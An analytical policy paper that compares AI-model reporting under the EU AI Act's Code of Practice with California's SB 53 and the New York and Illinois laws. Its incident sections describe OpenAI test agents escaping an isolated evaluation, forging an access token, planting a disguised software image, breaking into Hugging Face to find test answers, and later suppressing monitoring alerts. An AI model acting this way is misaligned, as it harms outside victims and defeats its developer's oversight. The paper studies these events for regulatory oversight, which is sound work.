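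The reasons for going ahead are harder to assess because the company writes the criteria it applies. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company must also leave a safety margin for weak testing and for safeguards that people get around. Within those limits, two companies could set different thresholds for unacceptable risk and each file a report consistent with its own framework. An official can therefore use the Model Report to check whether a company followed its criteria, but needs other sources to judge whether the criteria were good. The most useful part of the reasoning is the conditions under which it would fail. If a company wrote that its case depended on no one finding a reliable way past a certain filter, and someone then published one, the AI Office would know that the case no longer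 held without having to redo the analysis.

The developer must include reports from outside evaluators in the file, as far as existing confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication allow. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why.

In addition to the Model Report, signatories keep a set of documents that the AI Office can request. The set includes a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the report only needs to outline, and a detailed account of the evaluations and safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions, but they need not gather those records in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

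### How officials might read the vague measures

Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate", "suitable" and "materially". The drafters wanted rules that would still work after rapid technical change, and they instructed readers to interpret the text according to its purpose. The drawback is that a company and an official can read the same sentence differently.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines one such passage, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It discusses how to interpret the commitment and what providers should do first. Companies' safety frameworks have to describe how these responsibilities are assigned, so the AI Office receives this information. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification.

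Under that measure, companies allocate four responsibilities "as suitable" across their organisation, from the board to the operational teams: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, monitoring and supporting the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. One arrangement counts as sufficient where it is appropriate to the model's risks. In it, a board committee oversees risk management, and executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, does the monitoring and has no responsibility for research or products. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides the assurance.

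A company that also puts its head of research in charge of monitoring can't rely on the presumption, because the same person would be building the model and watching its risks. The company may still comply with the measure, since the presumption covers only one way of doing so. An official would have to decide whether the company's alternative is "suitable", a term that offers little guidance.

The study answers such questions the way lawyers interpret any EU law, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers two general principles that can conflict. Proportionality supports lighter demands on a small company with modest risks, while *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect, would count against accepting an organisation chart that nobody follows. The study then combines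 this analysis with practice in other safety-critical industries to set out priorities for each measure, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

These are recommendations, so a company can still organise itself differently, but it would be wise to explain why. The choice of subject is a little surprising, because settling how long "a reasonable amount of time" is for updating a Model Report would have more effect on what the AI Office knows about a model.

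### Who has signed

On 1 August 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

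A company owes a Model Report only for a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many reports to expect. The drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, and their examples were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three companies that have all signed.

xAI is in the same position as the full signatories on Model Reports. Because it signed only one chapter of the code, it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties, including the technical documentation required by Article 53. But the chapter it signed already commits it to keeping a detailed description of its evaluations for the AI Office.

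Meta, the most prominent company missing from the list, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on it either. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model on the EU market has the same legal duties as a signatory. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep its documentation ready. But it has not committed to deliver a framework or a Model Report, and it has to satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The easiest way to do so might be to submit a document very like a Model Report, since officials will have the Code's version in mind.

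The AI Office can expect regular files from signatories, so it may know least about the companies that did not agree to cooperate. It can correct this only by sending formal requests to non-signatories more readily, which takes staff time that the scheduled filings were meant to save.

### What is known about the reports so far

There appears to be no public count of the Model Reports the AI Office has received, and no public assessment of their quality. The Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but not the number of reports they have filed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a particular company filed on time, used the 15-day delay or shortened its report by referring to an earlier model. Signatories must publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but a summary doesn't show what the full report contained or when the AI Office received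 it.

There is little indirect evidence about whether the Model Reports have been adequate. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed the safety chapter at its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A year after the Code appeared, companies and officials were still working out how to put particular measures into practice. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and external evaluations, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. The Commission has not named the recipients, and some may have been non-signatories that had never promised a report, so the requests do not establish that the Model Reports were inadequate.

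The AI Office may also have too few people to read these files closely. When the Code came out, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter praised the Office's technical staff but warned that there were too few of them. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they backed a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and said it was nobody's job to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the Office. A Model Report could take a specialist team weeks to check properly, and each leading developer may owe a new or updated one at least every six months.

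## Public reports and confidential summaries under US state laws

Cal OES receives much less from developers than the AI Office does. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to produce three kinds of document, but the developer publishes two on its own website and sends only the third, a confidential summary, to the state.

| Document | What it covers | When it is due | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
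| Safety framework | How the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk across its frontier models | Always on the website, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | One new or substantially modified model | Before release or at the same time | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Cal OES |

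### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three documents depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, storage of, use of or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

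- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

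Two of these conditions may exclude some very large harms. Suppose that criminals used copies of one model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses. The losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents, none of them near the threshold. Or suppose that a gang used a model to attack a power grid and supervised it at every step. That attack would probably fall outside the definition however many people died, because humans supervised the model and it never escaped anyone's control. The EU's Code of Practice lists cyberattacks whether or not humans supervise the model, and it also covers large-scale manipulation of people, which California's definition omits.

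It can be hard to judge whether human oversight is "meaningful". For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity by attacking a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A person who sets the goal and does nothing more has probably not provided meaningful oversight, in which case tests for this ability are assessments of catastrophic risk. But a company that took the opposite view could leave these tests out of its filings.

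### The published safety framework

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. The most important for risk evaluations are its capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards once a model reaches them, how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside evaluators. The others include the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

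SB 53 does not specify which tests companies must run or what level of risk would require them to withhold a model. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes this as a lighter touch than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. SB 53 lets companies decide the details of its requirements as they work out best practices.

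A large developer must comply with the framework it writes. If it commits to having an outside laboratory test every new model for cyber capabilities before release, it has to arrange those tests. A commitment to use outside testers "where appropriate" requires almost nothing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise vague wording, although the state needs specific commitments.

A company can also weaken its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but sets no standard for the justification and does not require advance notice. The company could work under the weaker framework for most of a month before anyone outside found out. Cal OES would learn of the change from the company's website, like everyone else, and would see the framework with any redactions the company had made, whereas signatories of the EU's Code give the AI Office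 an unredacted framework.

### The transparency report, compared with a real system card

Every frontier developer must publish seven items about a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can put all this in a system card, the long document that developers often publish with a model.

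Most of the seven basic items are product facts that reveal little about danger. The table compares the restrictions on use and the four summaries with what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Statutory item | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | It limited advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Cyber tests under its Preparedness Framework, with their methods |
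| Results | Individual scores and the conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular's tests, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges |
| Other steps under the framework | A public summary of the internal Safeguards Report |

OpenAI published much more than this list requires. The law calls for a summary of results, so a company could probably comply with a page or two reporting that it tested the model, that the model reached a certain level, that an outside laboratory took part and that the company strengthened its safeguards. The methods and individual scores go beyond that. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed industry best practice, so OpenAI could publish a much less detailed card next time without obviously breaking the law.

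The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what a sparse report can leave out. A company might break this rule if it publicised a reassuring score while knowing that the test was faulty. It would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

It is also somewhat unclear which assessments belong in the report, because the duty covers only those the company conducts under its SB 53 framework. OpenAI tested Astra under its Preparedness Framework, but it has also released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A company with two frameworks could argue that tests under one fall outside the duty. The argument would be weak if the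 second framework relied on the first, but the statute does not rule it out.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic grading of the 2026 frameworks and transparency reports against SB 53. Such a study would show whether Astra's card is typical or unusually full.

### The confidential summary of internal use

Transparency reports cover only models that a company releases, but some of the most serious risks may arise before release. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents, most of them instances of an unreleased research model, carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation for which the company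 had turned off some safeguards. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on the research model because OpenAI had not deployed it.

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use. Amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for Cal OES, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governments usually accept confidentiality in exchange for more detail, as the AI Office does with Model Reports, but California gets only a summary.

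Companies file the summaries through an online portal, which also takes reports of critical safety incidents. *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq guide for company lawyers, noted that Cal OES had not yet released its reporting system and was giving out interim contact details. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which now links to the portal, repeats the statute's sentence on summaries without adding a template or a list of contents. The form inside the portal could ask for more than the statute requires, but SB 53 does not clearly oblige a company to provide it.

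The duty covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, so a company must summarise every such assessment it makes. But it has a lot of freedom over which assessments to make, because SB 53 has no separate duty to test a model before using it internally. The closest requirement is that the company follow its framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages these risks. The statute also does not define "internal use", so a company might argue that agents in a test, like those that attacked Hugging Face, were not in use.

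Suppose a hypothetical company starts using an unreleased model in January to write the company's code. In its framework, the company has promised to assess a model before extensive internal use and again after any "major" gain in capability. It assesses the model in January and sends Cal OES a summary at the end of March. In April, further training makes the model much better at hacking, but the company decides that the gain is not major. It therefore does no new assessment and has none to summarise for Cal OES at the end of June.

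Cal OES would have trouble interpreting that silence, which could mean that the risk is unchanged, that the company has stopped assessing it, or that the company missed a filing. The statute does not clearly require a company to report that it made no assessments. Even a diligent company's summary could describe work that was three months old. The work could be older if the company set a longer schedule, which it may do if the schedule is reasonable and it informs Cal OES in writing.

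### Whether Cal OES can ask for more

SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the evaluation behind a summary. The office must run the filing system, protect the summaries, review incident reports from developers and produce an annual report on those incidents, but the statute does not require it to review the summaries. Officials can informally ask a company for more information. The company might agree in order to maintain good relations with the state, but it could refuse.

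There is no procedure for rejecting a summary that lacks detail either. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to transmit a "compliant document", but the law does not list what a compliant summary contains. A company that wrote only that it had assessed its internal models and found the risks acceptable could argue that this was a summary.

The state would have two decent replies. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include alerting policymakers to serious risks, and a single sentence cannot do that. The ban on misleading statements also seems to cover both public and confidential documents, so a summary that concealed an alarming result could break the law. The second argument is stronger, but the state could use it only if it knew about the result, perhaps from a whistleblower.

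Cal OES cannot compel a new test. If a company skipped a test that its framework promised, the Attorney General could sue, but SB 53 provides for a civil penalty rather than an order to run the test. If the framework never promised the test, SB 53 provides no remedy. Other California law may give the Attorney General investigative powers, which SB 53 leaves intact.

Cal OES holds the summaries but cannot sue, and it may be unable to share them with the Attorney General, who can. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports and certain whistleblower reports, but not the summaries, to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Cal OES must also restrict the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". A state lawyer investigating the company might qualify, but the text is unclear.

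### What New York changes

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's filing duties, often word for word, but gives the receiving office more to work with. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original wording, so earlier descriptions of the Act can be badly out of date.

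New York will require large developers to publish a framework on the same ten matters as California's and a transparency report with the same contents. New York's wording on the framework is slightly stricter, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each matter, whereas California's must describe how the company "approaches" it. The stricter wording might help the state object to a framework that mostly states good intentions.

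New York's internal-use summaries will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. They are due every three months, as in California, but a company that wants another schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. This provides a link, missing in California, between the office that receives the evidence and the official who can sue.

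A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Registration is due to start in November 2026. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, one of whom must handle official inquiries. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or ownership of the model changes, and pays a share of the office's running costs. The statement provides no evidence about a model's dangers, but the fees should help the office pay people to read the summaries.

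The office might be able to use the disclosure statement to obtain test results, because the Act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and lets the office make rules. But these provisions may cover only details like the names, addresses and owners that the Act lists next. This narrower reading seems better, because the form is due only every two years and test results go out of date in months. Still, New York has at least an argument for requesting results, while California has no comparable clause.

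Narayan proposes that New York share the confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would need no new legislation in New York. More states would receive the summaries, though the summaries would not be any more detailed.

### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Annual disclosure statements and the ban on false statements start on 1 January 2027, while the frameworks, transparency reports and independent audits start a year later. The main addition is the annual audit, which no other state requires.

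Illinois, like the other two states, requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a state agency. In Illinois, that agency is the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, differed from California's law in two further ways. The agency had to agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one, and the summaries in the transparency report had to be machine-readable, so that software could collect and compare what different companies reported. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect the number of covered models to reach about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which would make this requirement more useful. A common format would make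 differences between companies' tests easier to find, though companies could still choose different tests.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main filing duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
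| Who decides on a schedule other than quarterly | The developer | The developer and the office | The developer and the agency, in the engrossed bill |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Annual disclosure statement |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Federal rules could displace more of the Illinois law than of the California and New York laws. In California and New York, a company may follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's incident reporting rules, but it must still publish its frameworks and reports and submit its summaries. The engrossed Illinois bill let a company satisfy the whole Act by following an equivalent federal rule, if that rule also required independent audits.

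### Whether transparency is enough

The statute supports ARI's complaint about verification. The complaint applies most strongly to the internal-use summaries, because outsiders cannot see them and Cal OES has no duty to review them. ARI does credit the law with letting the public and independent experts criticise what companies publish. ARI also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

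AEI defends mandated transparency partly by arguing that it holds developers to their safety commitments. SB 53 turns specific promises into legal duties without requiring legislators to guess which tests will still make sense in a year, but vague promises leave little to enforce. Astra's card is evidence that a company may publish much more than the minimum, but the minimum matters most for companies that would rather publish nothing. The Legislature set it quite low, even though it had such companies in mind when it found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

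The case for a narrow law is persuasive on the choice of tests, but it is not a reason to deny Cal OES the power to request the results of tests that a company has already run. That power would not write any particular test into law, and it would require little work from a company, since the documents exist. The EU's rules already include a power like this.

The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote treats SB 53 as a first step and focuses on making it work. It identifies three early decisions as especially important, namely which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It also calls for a stronger capacity for evaluation, and recommends that California ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.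 That last recommendation would make the internal-use summaries more important, because a laboratory would do this research with unreleased models.

The report's favourable view of the state's power to verify claims is hard to reconcile with the text on internal-use summaries, under which any checking would depend on the company's cooperation or on powers from other laws. The report may still influence how Cal OES uses its powers, since one of the report's writers now works there. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

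Newsom has moved closer to ARI's position. His executive order of 18 September asked for proposals to use outside organisations' standards to verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations that followed on 18 November would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. With its own standards, the state could object to a vague framework even if the company had followed it fully.

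One of the November proposals would also give the state more information about internal use by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Because this is a number rather than a judgement, a company would find it harder to obscure in a summary. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly decide whether to sign any bill they pass.

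## Reporting of serious incidents

Model Reports and transparency reports are based on tests that the developer chose, ran and interpreted. Incident reports give officials evidence to check them against. If a company tells the AI Office that its safeguards are adequate and an attacker then gets past them, the evaluation was wrong or at least incomplete. Sometimes the testing itself causes harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unclear whether the laws then in force required OpenAI to tell a government.

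### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applied in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU fundamental-rights obligations | Without undue delay | Yes |
| Code of Practice | The Act's serious incidents, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | Yes, for signatories |
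| SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | No, from 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 did not apply yet either, which leaves the EU and California rules for judging the July incident.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the Code's reporting deadlines according to the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model was the cause.

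The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action the company recommends to officials. The root cause analysis can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, one would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

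It is unclear whether a serious cybersecurity breach, which falls under the Code's five-day deadline, must be reported if it causes none of the harms listed in the Act. The Act's list does not include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A breach may therefore be reportable only if it also causes a listed harm, in which case the Code merely shortens the deadline. Alternatively, the drafters may have regarded a serious breach as reportable in itself. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, a different category under the Act, but expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

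SB 53 has a narrower definition. Under the California Legislature's text, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

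The 24-hour rule applies only to future danger, so if a model has already caused a death but nobody else is at risk, the developer has the full 15 days. The urgent notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES. The ordinary report can be very short, because the law requires the form to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved. The form does not have to cover the root cause, which officials would most need to judge the developer's evaluations.

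### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents' only available tool for fetching software was a package server called Artifactory, which they used first to exchange messages and then to get out of the environment.

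There were warning signs by 26 May. Agents in other runs had already used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the paths it knew about. It told the maker of Artifactory about the flaw on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

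Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the next day one of them used a previously unknown flaw to get past OpenAI's network controls. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production infrastructure using login credentials they had found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

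Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but did not name OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) issued a public statement on 21 July.

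The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released, and an internal research prototype, which did most of the work and which OpenAI never intended to release. It matters for two reasons to an official reading OpenAI's evaluations. The agents were looking for the answers instead of solving the problems as intended, so a high score from an affected run might not measure hacking skill as the test's designers meant. OpenAI also found afterwards that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That finding is reassuring about ChatGPT, but much less so about models that a laboratory tests or uses internally without those protections.

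### Did EU law require a report?

Serious harm to property is enough to trigger the EU duty, even if nobody is injured. It is debatable whether this incident caused such harm. The agents gained administrator-level control of a cluster of Hugging Face's servers, which then required cleanup, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The fundamental-rights category might apply if the agents exposed personal data protected by EU law. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached customer data.

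The case for reporting is stronger under the Code, which mentions cyberattacks by name and is to be read in light of its purpose. As a signatory, OpenAI would have been safer to report. But if the Code cannot extend the Act's definition of a serious incident, OpenAI had a respectable argument that none had occurred.

The EU AI Act excludes research models that have not reached the market. This exclusion probably covered the research prototype, since it was never intended for the market. One of the Act's recitals supports the opposite view, because it refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But recitals help to interpret a law and cannot normally extend it, and this one is more naturally read as referring to the development of models that the Act already covers.

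A duty to report is easier to establish for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The Code applies even if a model is only indirectly involved, so the prototype's larger role would not excuse OpenAI from reporting what GPT-5.6 did. This assumes that the model was on the EU market and was not built on a pre-training run for which OpenAI still had until August 2027 to comply.

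The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a model that deceived its developer would not by itself trigger the duty to report. For example, a model that disabled its monitoring and did nothing else would fall outside the definition.

### Did California law require a report?

SB 53 also covers unreleased models, so it covered the prototype if the model's training compute was above the threshold. That seems likely, but the compute figure is not public. California's law is better than the EU's in its coverage of unreleased models.

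The harm requirements make it hard to treat the episode as a reportable incident. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one is reported to have been hurt. The category for weights also requires an injury. The most natural reading of the catastrophic-risk category requires that mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss have already happened. A state lawyer could argue that smaller harm from such a risk is enough, since the clause refers only to "harm". That seems a stretch, because a risk of a billion-dollar loss has hardly materialised if the loss was far smaller.

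That leaves deception, which requires no injury. The agents forged an access token to make themselves administrators of Artifactory, and one run also planted its own software image under the name of a trusted one. These are deceptive techniques in the ordinary sense, and they got around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents deceived software, not the company, and that they were trying to pass a test. The second reply is weaker because the text does not require a particular motive.

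The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not the subversion of OpenAI's own controls. The hardest element is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and concluded in its report that autonomous agents can successfully attack hardened production systems. On balance, there was a good case for reporting the incident under this category, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have made several arguments against it.

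A later discovery may fit the category better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that it had found internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because those agents were deployed, it would be harder for OpenAI to invoke the exception for evaluations. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

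### When the clock started

The deadlines depend on what OpenAI had to know. Three dates are plausible. The table assumes for the sake of argument that the incident was reportable under both sets of rules.

| Starting date | What OpenAI knew | Code's five-day deadline | SB 53's 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Test agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | 2 July | 12 July |
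| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face | 25 July | 4 August |

For the attack on Hugging Face itself, the reporting period most plausibly started on 20 July under both rules. Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and OpenAI had no evidence of that before that date. Under SB 53, it starts on "discovering the critical safety incident". The developer has to explain why the incident qualifies, which suggests that it must first know enough to recognise one. But taken too far, that reading would let a company delay the deadline by being slow to classify what it had found.

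The earlier dates matter only if the compromise of OpenAI's own server was itself a reportable incident. The forged token somewhat supports that argument in California. The argument is weaker under the EU rules, because the damage was to OpenAI's own research systems and the prototype may not have been covered. If it had succeeded there with a starting date of 5 July, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office by the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, counting from 20 July.

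### What governments are known to have received

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, according to a letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The first known report to the federal government therefore came from the victim, which could describe the attack but not the test that had produced it.

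There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI filed an incident report with Cal OES or the AI Office. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July, promptly once it had made the connection, but a blog post does not discharge a duty to file with a regulator.

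California later obtained more information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint in the state's November lawsuit, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were self-reported and are not confirmed attacks, and many may have been minor. It is not known whether OpenAI reported any of them through the incident portal.

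### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

Australia does not appear to have had a law requiring AI developers to report an incident of this kind. Its Privacy Act requires notification of serious data breaches, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data. In this case that would be an Australian public body, which had not noticed the intrusion and so could not report it. Australian AI law therefore does not seem to have required OpenAI's notice.

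The foreign rules probably would not have filled the gap. SB 53 does not limit incidents to California, but with no known injury the state would again have to rely on the deception category. The EU's fundamental-rights category concerns obligations under EU law, so it would not normally cover access to Australian records. Even if either rule had applied, the report would have gone to Sacramento or Brussels rather than to Australia. OpenAI took at least ten days to notify Australia, even if it discovered the access on the last day of August. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

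### Where the duties fall short

All of the deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in ended to connect it to its own agents, and at least a month and possibly two to learn of the access to Medicare. A company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring, which is the wrong incentive. The Code partly corrects for this by making signatories search media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. In California, Cal OES accepts reports from the public, so a victim could file one. But Hugging Face did not know on 16 July whose model had attacked it, and Cal OES must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's.

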